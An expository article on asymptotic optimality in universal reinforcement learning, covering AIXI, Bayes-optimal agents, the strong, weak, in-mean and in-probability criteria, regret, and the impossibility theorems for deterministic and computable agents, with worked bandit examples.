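# Asymptotic optimality of universal reinforcement-learning agents and its limits

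## Agents, environments and the meaning of "eventually optimal"

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. After each action, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Most of the theory assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can revisit until it learns the best action in each. Universal reinforcement learning drops this assumption. The environment may follow any rule that a computer program could carry out, and the question is whether a single agent can learn to act well under every such rule.

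An agent that starts without knowing its environment has to try things, and some of them will be mistakes, so it can't be expected to act optimally from the first step. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement, that the agent's performance approach the best possible over time. Interest in this property grew out of a conjecture about AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Hutter conjectured that its performance, averaged over time, would eventually be optimal in all of them, but Laurent Orseau showed that this was false. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) later gave the property the definitions now in use.

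### The interaction loop

The standard set-up, described in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), divides time into steps. At step t the agent takes an action a_t and receives an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The sets of possible actions, observations and rewards are finite. The history h_t is the list of all actions, observations and rewards before step t.

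A policy π assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. An environment ν assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. The true environment, the one the agent is actually in, is written μ. Together, π and μ determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. "With probability 1" always refers to this distribution.

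Simpler theories restrict how much of the history may matter. In a multi-armed bandit, the reward depends only on the latest action. In a Markov decision process, the next response depends only on the latest observation and action. In a general environment, the whole history may matter. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which the reward is 0 unless the agent's action is the word "prime" or "composite", whichever correctly describes the number of the current step. No finite table of states can describe this environment, although a very short program can.

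Without the restriction, the agent's situation is its whole history. The agent never faces the same situation twice, because each history is longer than the one before, so it cannot learn by averaging over repeated visits. It can instead keep a list of candidate environments and check each one against what has happened so far.

The usual choice is the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter defend it with the Church–Turing thesis, the unprovable hypothesis that a Turing machine can compute anything computable in the intuitive sense. Applied to physics, the hypothesis becomes the claim that the universe is computable, perhaps with a source of random noise. If that is true, the computable environments are the largest class worth considering. Leike adds that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a physical system of finite volume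 and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. The class also has a technical advantage. It is countable because programs are finite strings, so an agent can give every environment in it a prior probability above zero.

Everything that follows assumes that the true environment μ belongs to the class M that the agent considers. This seems a mild assumption for such a large class, but the theory also makes a stronger one, that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a program playing chess, but not for a robot whose computations are physical events in the world it is trying to predict. Leike notes that the theory of decisions for such embedded agents is still underdeveloped. The theory of asymptotic optimality also ignores computational limits, so it concerns what an agent could learn with unlimited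 computation.

### Value and the effective horizon

The sum of an infinite stream of rewards may be infinite, which would leave the agent unable to compare two policies. The usual remedy is a discount function, which gives the reward at step k a weight γ_k and lets the weights shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Write Γ_t for the total weight from step t onward, γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} and so on. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h_t is then

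V_ν^π(h_t) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ Σ γ_k r_k ], with the sum running over k = t, t+1, t+2, …

The expectation E is over the randomness of both the policy and the environment from step t on. Dividing by Γ_t rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1, so a constant reward of 1 has value 1 and a constant reward of 1/2 has value 1/2 at every t. Without this factor, the value of every policy would go to 0 as the remaining discount weight shrinks, and every claim of optimality in the limit would be trivially true. The optimal value V_μ^∗(h_t) is the highest value that any policy can attain in μ from history h_t onward.

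The most common choice is geometric discounting, γ_k = γ^k for a fixed number γ below 1. The value then becomes (1−γ)(r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …). With γ = 0.9, the current reward carries 10% of the weight, the next one 9%, and the one after that 8.1%. Suppose an agent could get a reward of 1/2 at every step but gets 0 at the current step and 1/2 at every later one. Its value is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, which is 0.05 less than it could have been.

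The effective horizon H_t(ε) measures how far ahead such an agent looks from time t. It is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight is left. For geometric discounting, it equals the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 22 steps for ε = 0.1 and 44 for ε = 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the horizons are 230 and 459 steps. Under geometric discounting the horizon does not depend on t, so the agent looks equally far ahead throughout its lifetime.

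Other discount functions make the agent more far-sighted as it ages, which Lattimore and Hutter compare to the way people generally become less myopic with age. With γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), the remaining weight Γ_t is exactly 1/t, and after k further steps a fraction t/(t+k) of it is left. That fraction falls to a tenth after 9t steps, which is 900 steps for an agent at step 100 and 90,000 for one at step 10,000. (Lattimore and Hutter index the horizon by the share of weight it contains, while Leike indexes it by the share left over, so their formulas look different.) The horizon's growth rate matters a great deal because an agent may have to follow a course of action for an entire horizon to learn its value.

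### What a Bayesian agent learns

An agent that does not know μ can still attach a prior weight w(ν) to each environment in M, with the weights adding up to 1. The average of all the environments under these weights is the Bayesian mixture,

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν,

and it behaves like an environment in its own right: it gives a probability for the next response after any history and action. As the history grows, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule,

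w(ν | h_t) = w(ν) · ν(h_t) / ξ(h_t),

where ν(h_t) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in h_t, given the actions in it. Environments that predicted the history well gain weight at the expense of those that predicted it badly.

In one two-armed bandit, arm 1 pays out with probability 2/3 and arm 0 with probability 1/3. A second bandit has the two probabilities swapped. An agent that starts with weight 1/2 on each bandit and sees arm 1 pay out raises its weight on the first bandit to 2/3. A second payout from arm 1 raises that weight to 4/5, and if arm 1 then fails to pay out, the weight falls back to 2/3. In deterministic environments, a single wrong prediction rules an environment out permanently.

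A Bayes-optimal agent picks, after each history, the action that maximises value in its mixture. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent whose prior gives each environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), up to a constant factor, where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has weight 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has weight of about one millionth. Program length depends on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs), so each choice of machine gives a different AIXI. AIXI's class is slightly wider than the computable environments, since it includes some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. No program can compute AIXI itself, and some of the known results about it are negative, but it still serves as a theoretical reference point.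 *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes "Universal AI", the name of Hutter's framework, as the theoretically well understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

Bayesian learning does come with a strong guarantee. For any policy π and any true environment μ in the class, with probability 1,

V_ξ^π(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t) → 0,

when the histories come from π acting in μ. In words, the agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do becomes accurate. The reason, as Leike derives it, is that the mixture contains μ with weight w(μ), so ξ can never give an event less than w(μ) times its true probability. If the agent began with a weight of 1/1,000 on the truth, its mixture underrates no history by more than a factor of 1,000, however long the history gets. A mixture whose forecasts stayed appreciably wrong would pile up a much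 larger factor than that. So the forecasts have to become right.

The agent's predictions become accurate for the policy that produced the histories, but not necessarily for any other policy. The following example shows how the agent can get stuck. Suppose a safe arm always gives reward 1/2, while a second arm always gives reward 1 in the environment ν_good and 0 in ν_bad. The agent starts with weight 0.05 on ν_good and 0.95 on ν_bad, and it discounts rewards geometrically with γ = 0.9.

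If the agent tries the second arm once, it learns which environment it is in. In ν_good it then has a reward of 1 forever, with value 1. In ν_bad it loses one reward and returns to the safe arm, with value 0.45. The expected value of trying is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775, which is less than the 0.5 from the safe arm, so the Bayes-optimal agent plays the safe arm. Both environments predict the same reward for that arm, so the agent's beliefs don't change and it faces the same calculation at the next step. It plays the safe arm forever, predicts its own rewards perfectly, and never finds out whether the second arm gives twice the reward. A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when exploring has the higher expected value under its prior, and this one would have tried the second arm at once if the initial weight on ν_good had been above 1/11.

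### Four versions of asymptotic optimality

Bayes-optimality is a standard that the agent's own prior sets. To say whether the agent has really learned to act well, one has to compare it with the best policy for the true environment. Write G_t for the gap at step t,

G_t = V_μ^∗(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t),

the difference between the best value attainable from the current history and the value of what the agent will actually do. The gap lies between 0 and 1, and it is random because the history is. A random sequence can tend to 0 in several senses, and each gives a version of asymptotic optimality. A policy has the property in question if the condition holds for every μ in the class M.

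| Version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Strong | G_t → 0 with probability 1 |
| Weak | (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_t)/t → 0 with probability 1 |
| In mean | E[G_t] → 0 |
| In probability | for every ε > 0, the probability that G_t exceeds ε → 0 |

Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak versions, for deterministic environments. The other two entered this literature with later work on environments that involve chance. In all four, a single policy has to succeed in every environment of the class. The policy can still adapt, because it is a function of the whole history. It can behave cautiously after histories that point to one kind of environment and boldly after histories that point to another.

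The strong version is the natural one. Lattimore and Hutter concede that the average in the weak version is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it to let an agent keep making serious errors forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero, because they believed that an agent could not learn the true environment otherwise. A stricter condition could, for instance, limit how fast the number of errors may grow. They chose the most lenient condition of this form that still made sense, and found that even this is unattainable under some discount functions.

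### What the versions mean for a bandit

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference between strong and weak optimality with the bandit already described, where arm 1 gives a reward with probability 2/3 and arm 0 with probability 1/3. The best policy always pulls arm 1 and has value 2/3. Each pull of arm 0 lowers the expected reward by 1/3, so the agent's value at step t falls short of the optimum by 1/3 times the discounted probability, given h_t, that it will pull arm 0. Strong optimality here means that the probability of pulling arm 1 tends to 1, while weak optimality means that the share of past pulls that went to arm 1 tends to 1.

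Three policies show how these conditions come apart. Let γ be 0.9 again.

Suppose the agent pulls arm 0 with probability 3% at every step. Its gap is a constant 0.01. The agent fails every version of asymptotic optimality, since neither the gap nor its average ever goes down.

Suppose instead that the agent pulls arm 0 with probability 1/t at step t. The gap is below 0.0004 by step 1,000 and continues to fall to 0, so the policy is strongly optimal in this bandit. The agent still pulls arm 0 infinitely often with probability 1, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. It pulls that arm about 14 times in the first million steps.

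If the agent pulls arm 0 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a schedule that Leike uses for a similar bandit, it makes 20 wrong pulls in the first million steps. The share of wrong pulls tends to zero, so the policy is weakly optimal. At each scheduled step, however, the agent is certain to pull the wrong arm, and the current reward carries a tenth of the weight, so the gap is at least 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033. Because this happens infinitely often, the policy is not strongly optimal.

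The agent with the fading probability and the agent with the timetable make about equally many mistakes, but only the first is strongly optimal. The gap compares values before the agent draws its next action, so a mistake that was very unlikely in advance adds little to the gap, while a scheduled mistake counts in full. Lattimore and Hutter say that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring. In the bandit, this is true of the deterministic policies they study, because the probability of pulling arm 1 is always 0 or 1 and can tend to 1 only by eventually staying at 1. An agent that randomises can instead keep exploring with a probability that tends to 0.

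### Which version implies which

Strong optimality implies the other three. If the gap tends to 0, so does its running average, which gives weak optimality. If the gap tends to 0 with probability 1, its expectation also tends to 0, because the gap never exceeds 1.

Optimality in mean and optimality in probability are equivalent, again because the gap G_t lies between 0 and 1. If the expected gap is small, a large gap is improbable, because by Markov's inequality the probability that G_t exceeds ε is at most E[G_t]/ε. Conversely, E[G_t] is at most ε plus the probability that G_t exceeds ε. For example, if the gap exceeds 0.01 with probability 0.02, its expectation is at most 0.03.

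Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, compare this property with the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory, under which the learner is nearly optimal with high probability after a stated number of steps. No such number is known for this property, and they think a concrete rate of convergence is probably impossible for a class as large as the computable environments.

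That leaves weak optimality and optimality in mean, and neither implies the other. The timetable policy shows that weak optimality does not imply optimality in mean. It is weakly optimal, but its expected gap is at least 0.033 at step 1,024 and at every later power of two, so the expected gap does not tend to 0.

For the other half, Leike refers to a textbook counterexample about sequences of random variables, a version of which works in the same bandit. Time is split into blocks of doubling length, with block n running from step 2^n to step 2^(n+1) − 1. At the start of block n, the agent randomly picks one arm to pull for the whole block, choosing arm 0 with probability 1/n and arm 1 otherwise.

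Before any lots are drawn, the probability that the agent pulls arm 0 at a given step in block n is 1/n, and it is lower in later blocks. The expected gap in block n is therefore at most 1/(3n), which tends to 0, so the policy is optimal in mean.

The lots are independent, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent draws infinitely many bad blocks. At the end of a bad block, more than half of the agent's steps so far lie inside that block. The gap is close to 1/3 throughout the block except in its last few steps, so the running average of the gap is then about 1/6 or more. Because this happens infinitely often, the average does not tend to 0, and the policy is not weakly optimal.

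According to Leike and colleagues, optimality in mean allows bad mistakes as long as they become improbable, while weak optimality allows them as long as the share of time they take up shrinks to zero. Someone who will own a single agent for a very long time has reason to prefer weak optimality, because it concerns the average over that agent's one history. Optimality in mean more directly addresses how the agent is likely to behave at a given late time.

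### Hutter's self-optimising property

Before these four versions existed, Hutter called policies "self-optimising" if their value converges to the optimal value. His main result about them concerns Bayes-optimal agents. Leike says this result has caused great confusion because Hutter's original statement did not say explicitly where the histories come from.

The theorem concerns a sequence of histories h_t that some policy π generates in the true environment μ. Suppose there are policies π_1, π_2, π_3, … such that, along this sequence, the gap between V_ν^∗(h_t) and the value of π_t in ν tends to 0 for every environment ν in the class. Then the gap between V_μ^∗(h_t) and the value of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ also tends to 0 along this sequence.

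The proof is short. Let B be the Bayes-optimal policy. At step t,

w(μ | h_t) · (V_μ^∗ − V_μ^B) ≤ Σ w(ν | h_t) · (V_ν^∗ − V_ν^B) ≤ Σ w(ν | h_t) · (V_ν^∗ − V_ν^π_t).

The first inequality holds because the left-hand side is one term of the middle sum and the other terms are nonnegative. The second holds because B by definition has the highest value in the posterior mixture, so replacing it with π_t cannot reduce the weighted gap. The right-hand side tends to 0 by assumption. One can show that the posterior weight of the true environment, w(μ | h_t), does not tend to 0 for any Bayesian agent whose class contains that environment. The gap V_μ^∗ − V_μ^B must therefore tend to 0.

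The phrase "along the same stream" limits the theorem. If π explores thoroughly, the theorem shows that a Bayesian agent that takes over from π's history will act almost optimally. To conclude that the agent is strongly optimal on its own, one has to show that the assumption also holds along the histories it generates itself. Those histories may contain very little exploration, as in the example of the agent that never tried the second arm.

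### An agent in a hopeless state counts as optimal

In the four versions of asymptotic optimality, the histories come from the agent itself. Both terms of the gap start from h_t, the history the agent has actually reached. The gap therefore compares the agent with what the best policy could achieve from that point, not with what that policy could have achieved by acting from the start.

In one simple environment, the agent's only real decision is whether to go left or right at step 1. Going right gives a reward of 1 forever, and going left gives 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. At step 1, an agent that is about to go left has a gap of 1 between the optimal value and its own. From step 2 onward both values are 0, because no policy can earn any reward after going left, so the gap is 0 too. Both this agent and one that goes right are therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in this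 environment.

Cohen and colleagues remark drily that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". Lattimore and Hutter regard this problem as a seemingly unavoidable consequence of learning where some mistakes are permanent, and observe that it also affects "probably approximately correct" algorithms for arbitrary finite Markov decision processes. This defence is partly fair. An agent that knows nothing about left and right cannot be blamed for choosing wrongly, and a standard that no learner could meet would not distinguish good learners from bad ones. But under the definition, an agent that had every reason to expect the trap and walked into it is also eventually optimal, so traps need separate treatment.

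### Regret

A different yardstick counts from the first step. The regret of policy π in environment μ over m steps is

R_m(π, μ) = max over π′ of E_μ^π′[r_1 + … + r_m] − E_μ^π[r_1 + … + r_m],

the expected total reward of the best policy for μ minus the expected total reward of the agent. There is no discounting. Each of the two policies starts at step 1 and lives with the history that it creates for itself. In the environment with the one decision, an agent that goes left has a regret of m: it loses 1,000 units of reward in the first 1,000 steps and another 1,000 in the next, although its gap has been 0 since step 2.

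Regret nearly always grows with m, so the usual target is sublinear regret, meaning that R_m/m, the average expected loss per step, tends to 0. For the bandit policies above, the regret is one third of the expected number of pulls of arm 0. After 2^20 steps, a little over a million, the figures are as follows.

| When the agent pulls arm 0 | Strong | Weak | In mean | Regret after 2^20 steps | Sublinear regret |
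|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 3% at every step | no | no | no | about 10,500 | no |
| With probability 1/t at step t | yes | yes | yes | about 5 | yes |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | yes | no | 7 | yes |
| Throughout block n, with probability 1/n | no | no | yes | about 19,600 | yes |

The policy with the doubling blocks is optimal in mean and has sublinear regret, yet after a million steps it has lost almost twice as much reward as the policy that errs 3% of the time and satisfies none of the conditions. The order reverses only after tens of billions of steps.

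## Impossibility results for deterministic and computable agents

Asymptotic optimality is often impossible when the class contains every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter proved a three-part theorem about deterministic policies, using only deterministic environments. If the discount function is computable, no such policy is strongly optimal. No computable policy is weakly optimal under any discount function. Under the discount function 1/(k(k+1)), no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not.

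The proofs follow a common pattern. We start with an environment μ in which the agent is assumed to do well, and find something the agent never does there, or eventually stops doing. We then construct an otherwise identical environment ν in which doing that would earn more reward. Because the agent doesn't do it, it receives the same rewards in ν as in μ. Since the agent is deterministic, it also takes the same actions, so it never discovers the higher reward.

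### No deterministic agent is strongly optimal

Suppose the agent has two actions, up and down, and discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9. In environment μ, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the best policy is to play up forever, which has value 1/2.

If the agent plays down three times in a row from step t, those steps carry 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the remaining weight. Its value at step t is then at most 0.729 × 1/2, about 0.36, and its gap is more than 0.13. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so from some step T on, it never plays down three times in a row.

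The twin ν is identical to μ before step T. From T onward, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down still gives 0, but once the agent plays down three times in a row, the third down and every later down give 1. At any step from T onward, an agent could play down forever and collect 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which has value 0.9² = 0.81. The strongly optimal agent from μ never plays down three times in a row, so it never gets a reward above 1/2. Its value in ν is therefore at least 0.31 below optimal at every step from T onward.

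For other discount functions, Lattimore and Hutter make the run just long enough to carry more than a quarter of the remaining weight, which gives a permanent gap of at least 1/4. The discount function has to be computable because a program for ν must compute the run's length. They think some incomputable discount functions probably admit strongly optimal policies, but these functions would be pathological.

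With γ = 0.9, the proof could have used single steps. Choosing down once lowers the value by 0.05, so a deterministic agent that is strongly optimal in μ must eventually stop choosing down. The general proof needs runs of downs because a single step may carry less and less weight over time. An agent with a growing horizon could keep trying single downs and remain strongly optimal in μ, yet never learn what a long run of downs leads to.

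The twin environment's program needs only the number T and a counter for consecutive downs. It does not contain the agent's policy, so the argument also covers policies that no program can compute. The proof uses only μ and one twin for each possible T, so an agent that considered only these environments, rather than the whole class, would face the same problem.

A weakly optimal agent can avoid it, at least with γ = 0.9, by playing down three times in a row starting at steps 4, 8, 16 and so on, forever. These tests take up a vanishing share of its time in μ, and the first test after step T unlocks the reward in ν.

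### Why the proof fails for randomised agents

Leike stresses that the result holds only for deterministic policies. For stochastic policies, the proof fails at the claim that a strongly optimal agent must have made its last run of downs by some step T. A run that was very improbable in advance hardly lowers the agent's value, as with the increasingly rare wrong pulls in the bandit. The probability of a run can therefore tend to 0 while the agent still makes infinitely many of them.

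The following policy does this for the environments above. At each step t, the agent independently plays down with probability 1/∛t and otherwise plays up. If it ever receives a reward of 1, it plays down from then on.

In μ, the policy's gap at step t is at most half the current probability of playing down. This bound is 0.05 at step 1,000 and 0.005 at step 1,000,000, and it tends to 0. The probability of three downs in a row from step t is about 1/t. These probabilities sum to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many such runs, including at least one after step T, whatever T is. In ν it then receives a reward of 1 forever. So this policy is strongly optimal in μ and all of its twins, which no deterministic policy can be.

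The probability of playing down must decrease slowly enough that the agent keeps making runs of three. If the agent played down with probability 1/t, it would still play down infinitely often, but the expected number of runs of three over its lifetime would be only 1/4. With probability 1 it would eventually stop making such runs, and it would miss the unlocked reward if T came after the last run.

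The agent also has to make a new draw at each step. If it drew once and then committed to playing down three times, then at the second step of each run it would be certain to play down twice more, and its gap in μ would be at least 0.095. This would happen infinitely often, so the agent would not be strongly optimal.

The policy can take a very long time to detect a change. If T is 1,000,000, the chance that it has unlocked the reward by step 2,000,000 is about one half, and until it does, it collects half the reward it could have had. Still, the impossibility result no longer applies, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a randomised agent that is strongly optimal in every computable environment, provided its horizon stays bounded.

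### No computable agent is weakly optimal

A more direct construction works for computable agents under any discount function. For any deterministic policy that a program can compute, there is an environment that runs the same program on the history so far to compute the policy's next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other.

The policy gets reward 0 at every step, while an agent that always did the opposite would get 1, so the gap and its running average both stay at 1. An agent following the policy cannot distinguish this environment from one in which every action gives reward 0.

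Consider an agent that starts with up, repeats an action if it has just yielded reward 1, and switches if it has just yielded 0. The environment built against it gives reward 1 only for down at odd steps and up at even steps. The agent therefore alternates between up and down without ever getting a reward. A slightly better learner would learn this pattern and exploit it, but that learner is also a program, so one can build an environment against it in the same way.

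Lattimore and Hutter say this part of their theorem contains no really new ideas. Shane Legg had already used the same construction against computable predictors. The construction does not apply to incomputable policies, because an environment that had to compute the actions of such a policy would itself be incomputable and so fall outside the class. The known weakly optimal agents for this class are incomputable.

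### Randomised programs and limit-computable agents

This construction may not work against an agent that runs on a computer with a source of random numbers, because an environment cannot predict the result of a fair coin toss. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether any such agent is weakly optimal. They thought it unlikely, but listed the possibility among the reasons not to be too discouraged by their theorem.

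For strong optimality, Cohen and colleagues say that a simple modification of the 2011 argument also rules out randomised computable policies. One modification that works is to reward the action the policy is less likely to take. If the agent plays up with probability 0.9, the environment gives a reward of 1 for down and 0 for up, so the agent's expected reward is 0.1. The agent does best against this environment by choosing each action with probability 1/2, which earns it 1/2 on average, when the rewarded action would have earned it 1.

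A program that can compute two probabilities to any desired accuracy may never be able to establish that they are exactly equal. The environment can therefore estimate both to within 0.05 and reward the action with the lower estimate. The true probability of that action is at most 0.55, so the agent's value is never above 0.55 and its gap is at least 0.45 at every step.

A gap that never falls below 0.45 also rules out weak optimality and optimality in mean. So a policy whose action probabilities are computable has none of the four properties in the class of all computable environments. This confirms Lattimore and Hutter's guess and shows that using random numbers does not give computable agents any of these properties.

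A further question is how far beyond the computable an optimal agent has to be. A function is limit-computable if some program produces, for each input, an endless series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although there may be no way to tell when the guesses have settled. For example, one can determine in the limit whether a program halts by running it, guessing "no" at first, and changing the guess to "yes" if it halts. The guess is eventually right in every case, but while it is "no", there is no general way to tell whether it will change.

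Leike proves that a limit-computable policy can be weakly optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. The proof assumes a computable, non-increasing sequence of tolerances ε_t that tends to 0, with a horizon H_t(ε_t) for which H_t(ε_t)/(t·ε_t) also tends to 0. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition. With γ = 0.9 and ε_t = 1/√t, the horizon is 66 steps and the ratio is 0.066 at step 1,000,000. At step 100,000,000, the horizon is 88 steps and the ratio is below 0.009.

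AIXI is not limit-computable, so the weakly optimal agent is less demanding in this respect. The construction described above does not work against this agent, because the environment would need the agent's final guess at each step.

Even so, nobody could use this agent as it stands, because an agent in the world has to act at some point. If it acts on its guess after an hour of computation, its policy is computable, and the impossibility result applies again.

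### When the agent looks too far ahead

The remaining part of the theorem concerns the discount function γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. At step t, the next t steps carry exactly half of the remaining weight.

In μ, let up give a reward of 1/2 and down a reward of 1/4. Suppose the agent plays down from step 1,000 to step 2,000. At step 1,000, about half of its remaining weight lies on this run, and it loses 1/4 with each down, so its gap is at least 1/8. The loss still ahead shrinks at a steady rate and is close to 0 by step 2,000, so the gap averages at least 1/16 over the run. The run makes up half of the steps so far, so the running average of the gap at step 2,000 is at least 1/32.

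The same holds, up to rounding, for a run from any step s to step 2s. If the agent made infinitely many such runs, the average gap would return to 1/32 or more infinitely often, and the agent would not be weakly optimal in μ. So a weakly optimal agent makes only finitely many, and there is a step T after which it never starts another. (Lattimore and Hutter use a cruder bound of 1/64, which is enough for the argument.)

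The environment ν is again identical to μ before step T. From step T on, up still gives reward 1/2, and down still gives reward 1/4 until the agent has played down at every step from some s ≥ T through 2s. After that, down gives reward 1.

Now compare two ways of acting from a step t after T. The agent never completes such a run, so its value is at most 1/2. If it played down forever instead, it would receive 1/4 on about half of the remaining weight and 1 on the other half, which gives

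1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8.

The difference is slightly less than 1/8 because the higher reward begins at step 2t + 1, but it approaches 1/8 as t grows (at t = 1,000, the value is 0.6248 and the difference is 0.1248). The average gap therefore doesn't tend to 0, so the agent is not weakly optimal in ν.

To learn whether a long run of downs is rewarded, the agent has to spend half of its life on one, and it has to do so repeatedly because the change could come at any time. With that much exploration, it fails to meet even a standard that allows infinitely many serious errors.

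Choosing at random before each run and then committing to the result does not help. Once the agent has drawn "down" and begun the run, the average gap rises just as it would in a planned run. Randomization can make such runs improbable at any given late time, but, as with the doubling blocks in the bandit, that helps only with optimality in mean.

### How fast the horizon may grow

The result depends on how the length of a useful experiment compares with the agent's age, not on the details of the discount function 1/(k(k+1)), which is convenient for calculation. With γ = 0.9, the next seven steps carry more than half of the remaining weight, whether the agent is at step 1,000 or 1,000,000. An older agent can repeat a seven-step experiment many times with negligible loss.

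Some discount functions fall in between, with a horizon that grows without limit but shrinks as a fraction of the agent's age. If the weight remaining at step t is e^(−√t), an agent at step 10,000 will see the remaining weight halve in 140 steps, which is 1.4% of its age. At step 1,000,000, halving takes 1,387 steps, or 0.14% of its age.

Lattimore and Hutter expected their negative result to hold whenever the horizon keeps returning to at least a fixed fraction of the agent's age t, though they predicted a messy proof. Lattimore later proved it in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*. As Leike states the result, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of computable environments if, for some ε, the ratio H_t(ε)/t of horizon to age does not tend to 0. This covers all discount functions of the form 1/k^β with β > 1. Weakly optimal policies do exist if the horizon grows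 steadily but more slowly than the agent's age.

Experiments shorter than the horizon are not enough, as an example from Leike shows. The agent can either take a small sure reward or follow a path that gives no reward along the way but may lead to a reward of 1 per step at its end. Suppose γ is again 0.9, the sure reward is 0.05, and the path is 22 steps long, which is the horizon for ε = 0.1. If the reward is there, the path is worth 0.9²² = 0.098, nearly twice as much as staying. An agent that turns back after 21 steps has learned nothing, because those steps look the same whether or not there is a reward at the end. Since the reward may appear at any time, one complete trip that finds nothing does not rule out a reward later.

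Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent whose horizon grows without bound, even slowly, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Their agent's forecasts become accurate over any fixed number of steps, but this does not guarantee accuracy over a number of steps that keeps growing. If they are right, the bounded horizon assumed in their proof is necessary for strong optimality.

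Giving up discounting does not avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter consider environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so an agent can maximise the undiscounted sum. They find that all of the negative results still hold in this setting, but their proof that weakly optimal agents exist does not.

### How much this matters

Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that the theorem looks bad for artificial general intelligence, since nobody can build an incomputable agent, but they give several reasons to think the problem is less serious than it seems.

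Their most substantial reply concerns the environment that rewards whatever a computable policy does not do. This is a single environment, and it is about as complex as the policy because its program has to contain the policy's program. It would be a strange coincidence for an environment to work against one particular agent unless someone had designed it to. They add that the reply is weaker when the environment contains another learning agent. Each agent might then gain by modelling the other, which could lead to an unbounded arms race in complexity.

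The reply is more reassuring for a sophisticated agent than for a crude one. The bad environment for a policy need not be more complex than the policy itself, so a simple agent may fail in a very simple environment. For example, the environment built against the agent that switches after every failure only alternates between two actions, which is about as simple as a changing environment can be.

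It also does not affect the other two constructions. The environments with a hidden reward after a long run of downs need the number T but not the agent's program, and even a T of one million takes only 20 bits to write down. Rewards that come only after long, unrewarded effort are also quite ordinary, so one cannot object that these counterexamples are contrived. Randomising removes the obstacle to strong optimality, and adopting a discount function whose horizon grows slowly enough removes the obstacle to weak optimality.

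Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to consider fewer environments. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a program with access to random numbers can run their weakly optimal agent if the class contains only computable environments and another program can list them all. A program can list, for instance, all deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards, though not all computable environments. The environment constructed to make the agent fail then lies outside the class. This class is already large, and perhaps a much larger one would also work.

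They also question asymptotic optimality as a standard, because people who use a learning system usually care about how it behaves fairly soon, and a property of the infinite limit doesn't describe that. They would welcome a formal account of good behaviour over shorter periods, but expect it to be hard to find. If none is found, one could accept that even weak asymptotic optimality is too strong a requirement and look for a weaker one that is still useful.

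A weaker optimality property may be too weak to be useful. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) gives Pareto optimality as an example. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike shows that every policy, even one that always takes the same action, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

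## Why AIXI and other Bayes-optimal agents fall short

If AIXI breaks ties between equally good actions by a fixed rule, it is deterministic, so the impossibility theorem for deterministic agents rules out strong optimality. Some deterministic agents achieve weak optimality under geometric discounting, but AIXI does not, whatever its prior. This is because a Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects the benefit to outweigh the reward it gives up.

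### The results in AIXI's favour

Hutter proved in 2002 that every Bayes-optimal agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Because every environment has a positive prior weight, such a policy would have a higher average value under the prior than the Bayes-optimal agent, which has the highest average by definition.

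His other main result was the self-optimising theorem. It shows that the Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimising in any class that admits a self-optimising policy, provided such policies come close to the optimum along the agent's own histories. People often leave out this condition when they summarise the theorem.

Leike explains that Hutter found an important class that meets the condition: ergodic finite Markov decision processes, in which, roughly, the agent can always get back to any state. The agent's effective horizon also has to grow without limit. Suppose 1,000 steps are enough to explore one of these processes thoroughly. With the discount function 1/(k(k+1)), those steps carry half of the remaining weight for an agent at step 1,000, but only 0.1% for an agent at step 1,000,000. An old agent could therefore forget everything, explore from scratch, and still get nearly the optimal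 value. This works after any history, including those the Bayes-optimal agent generates.

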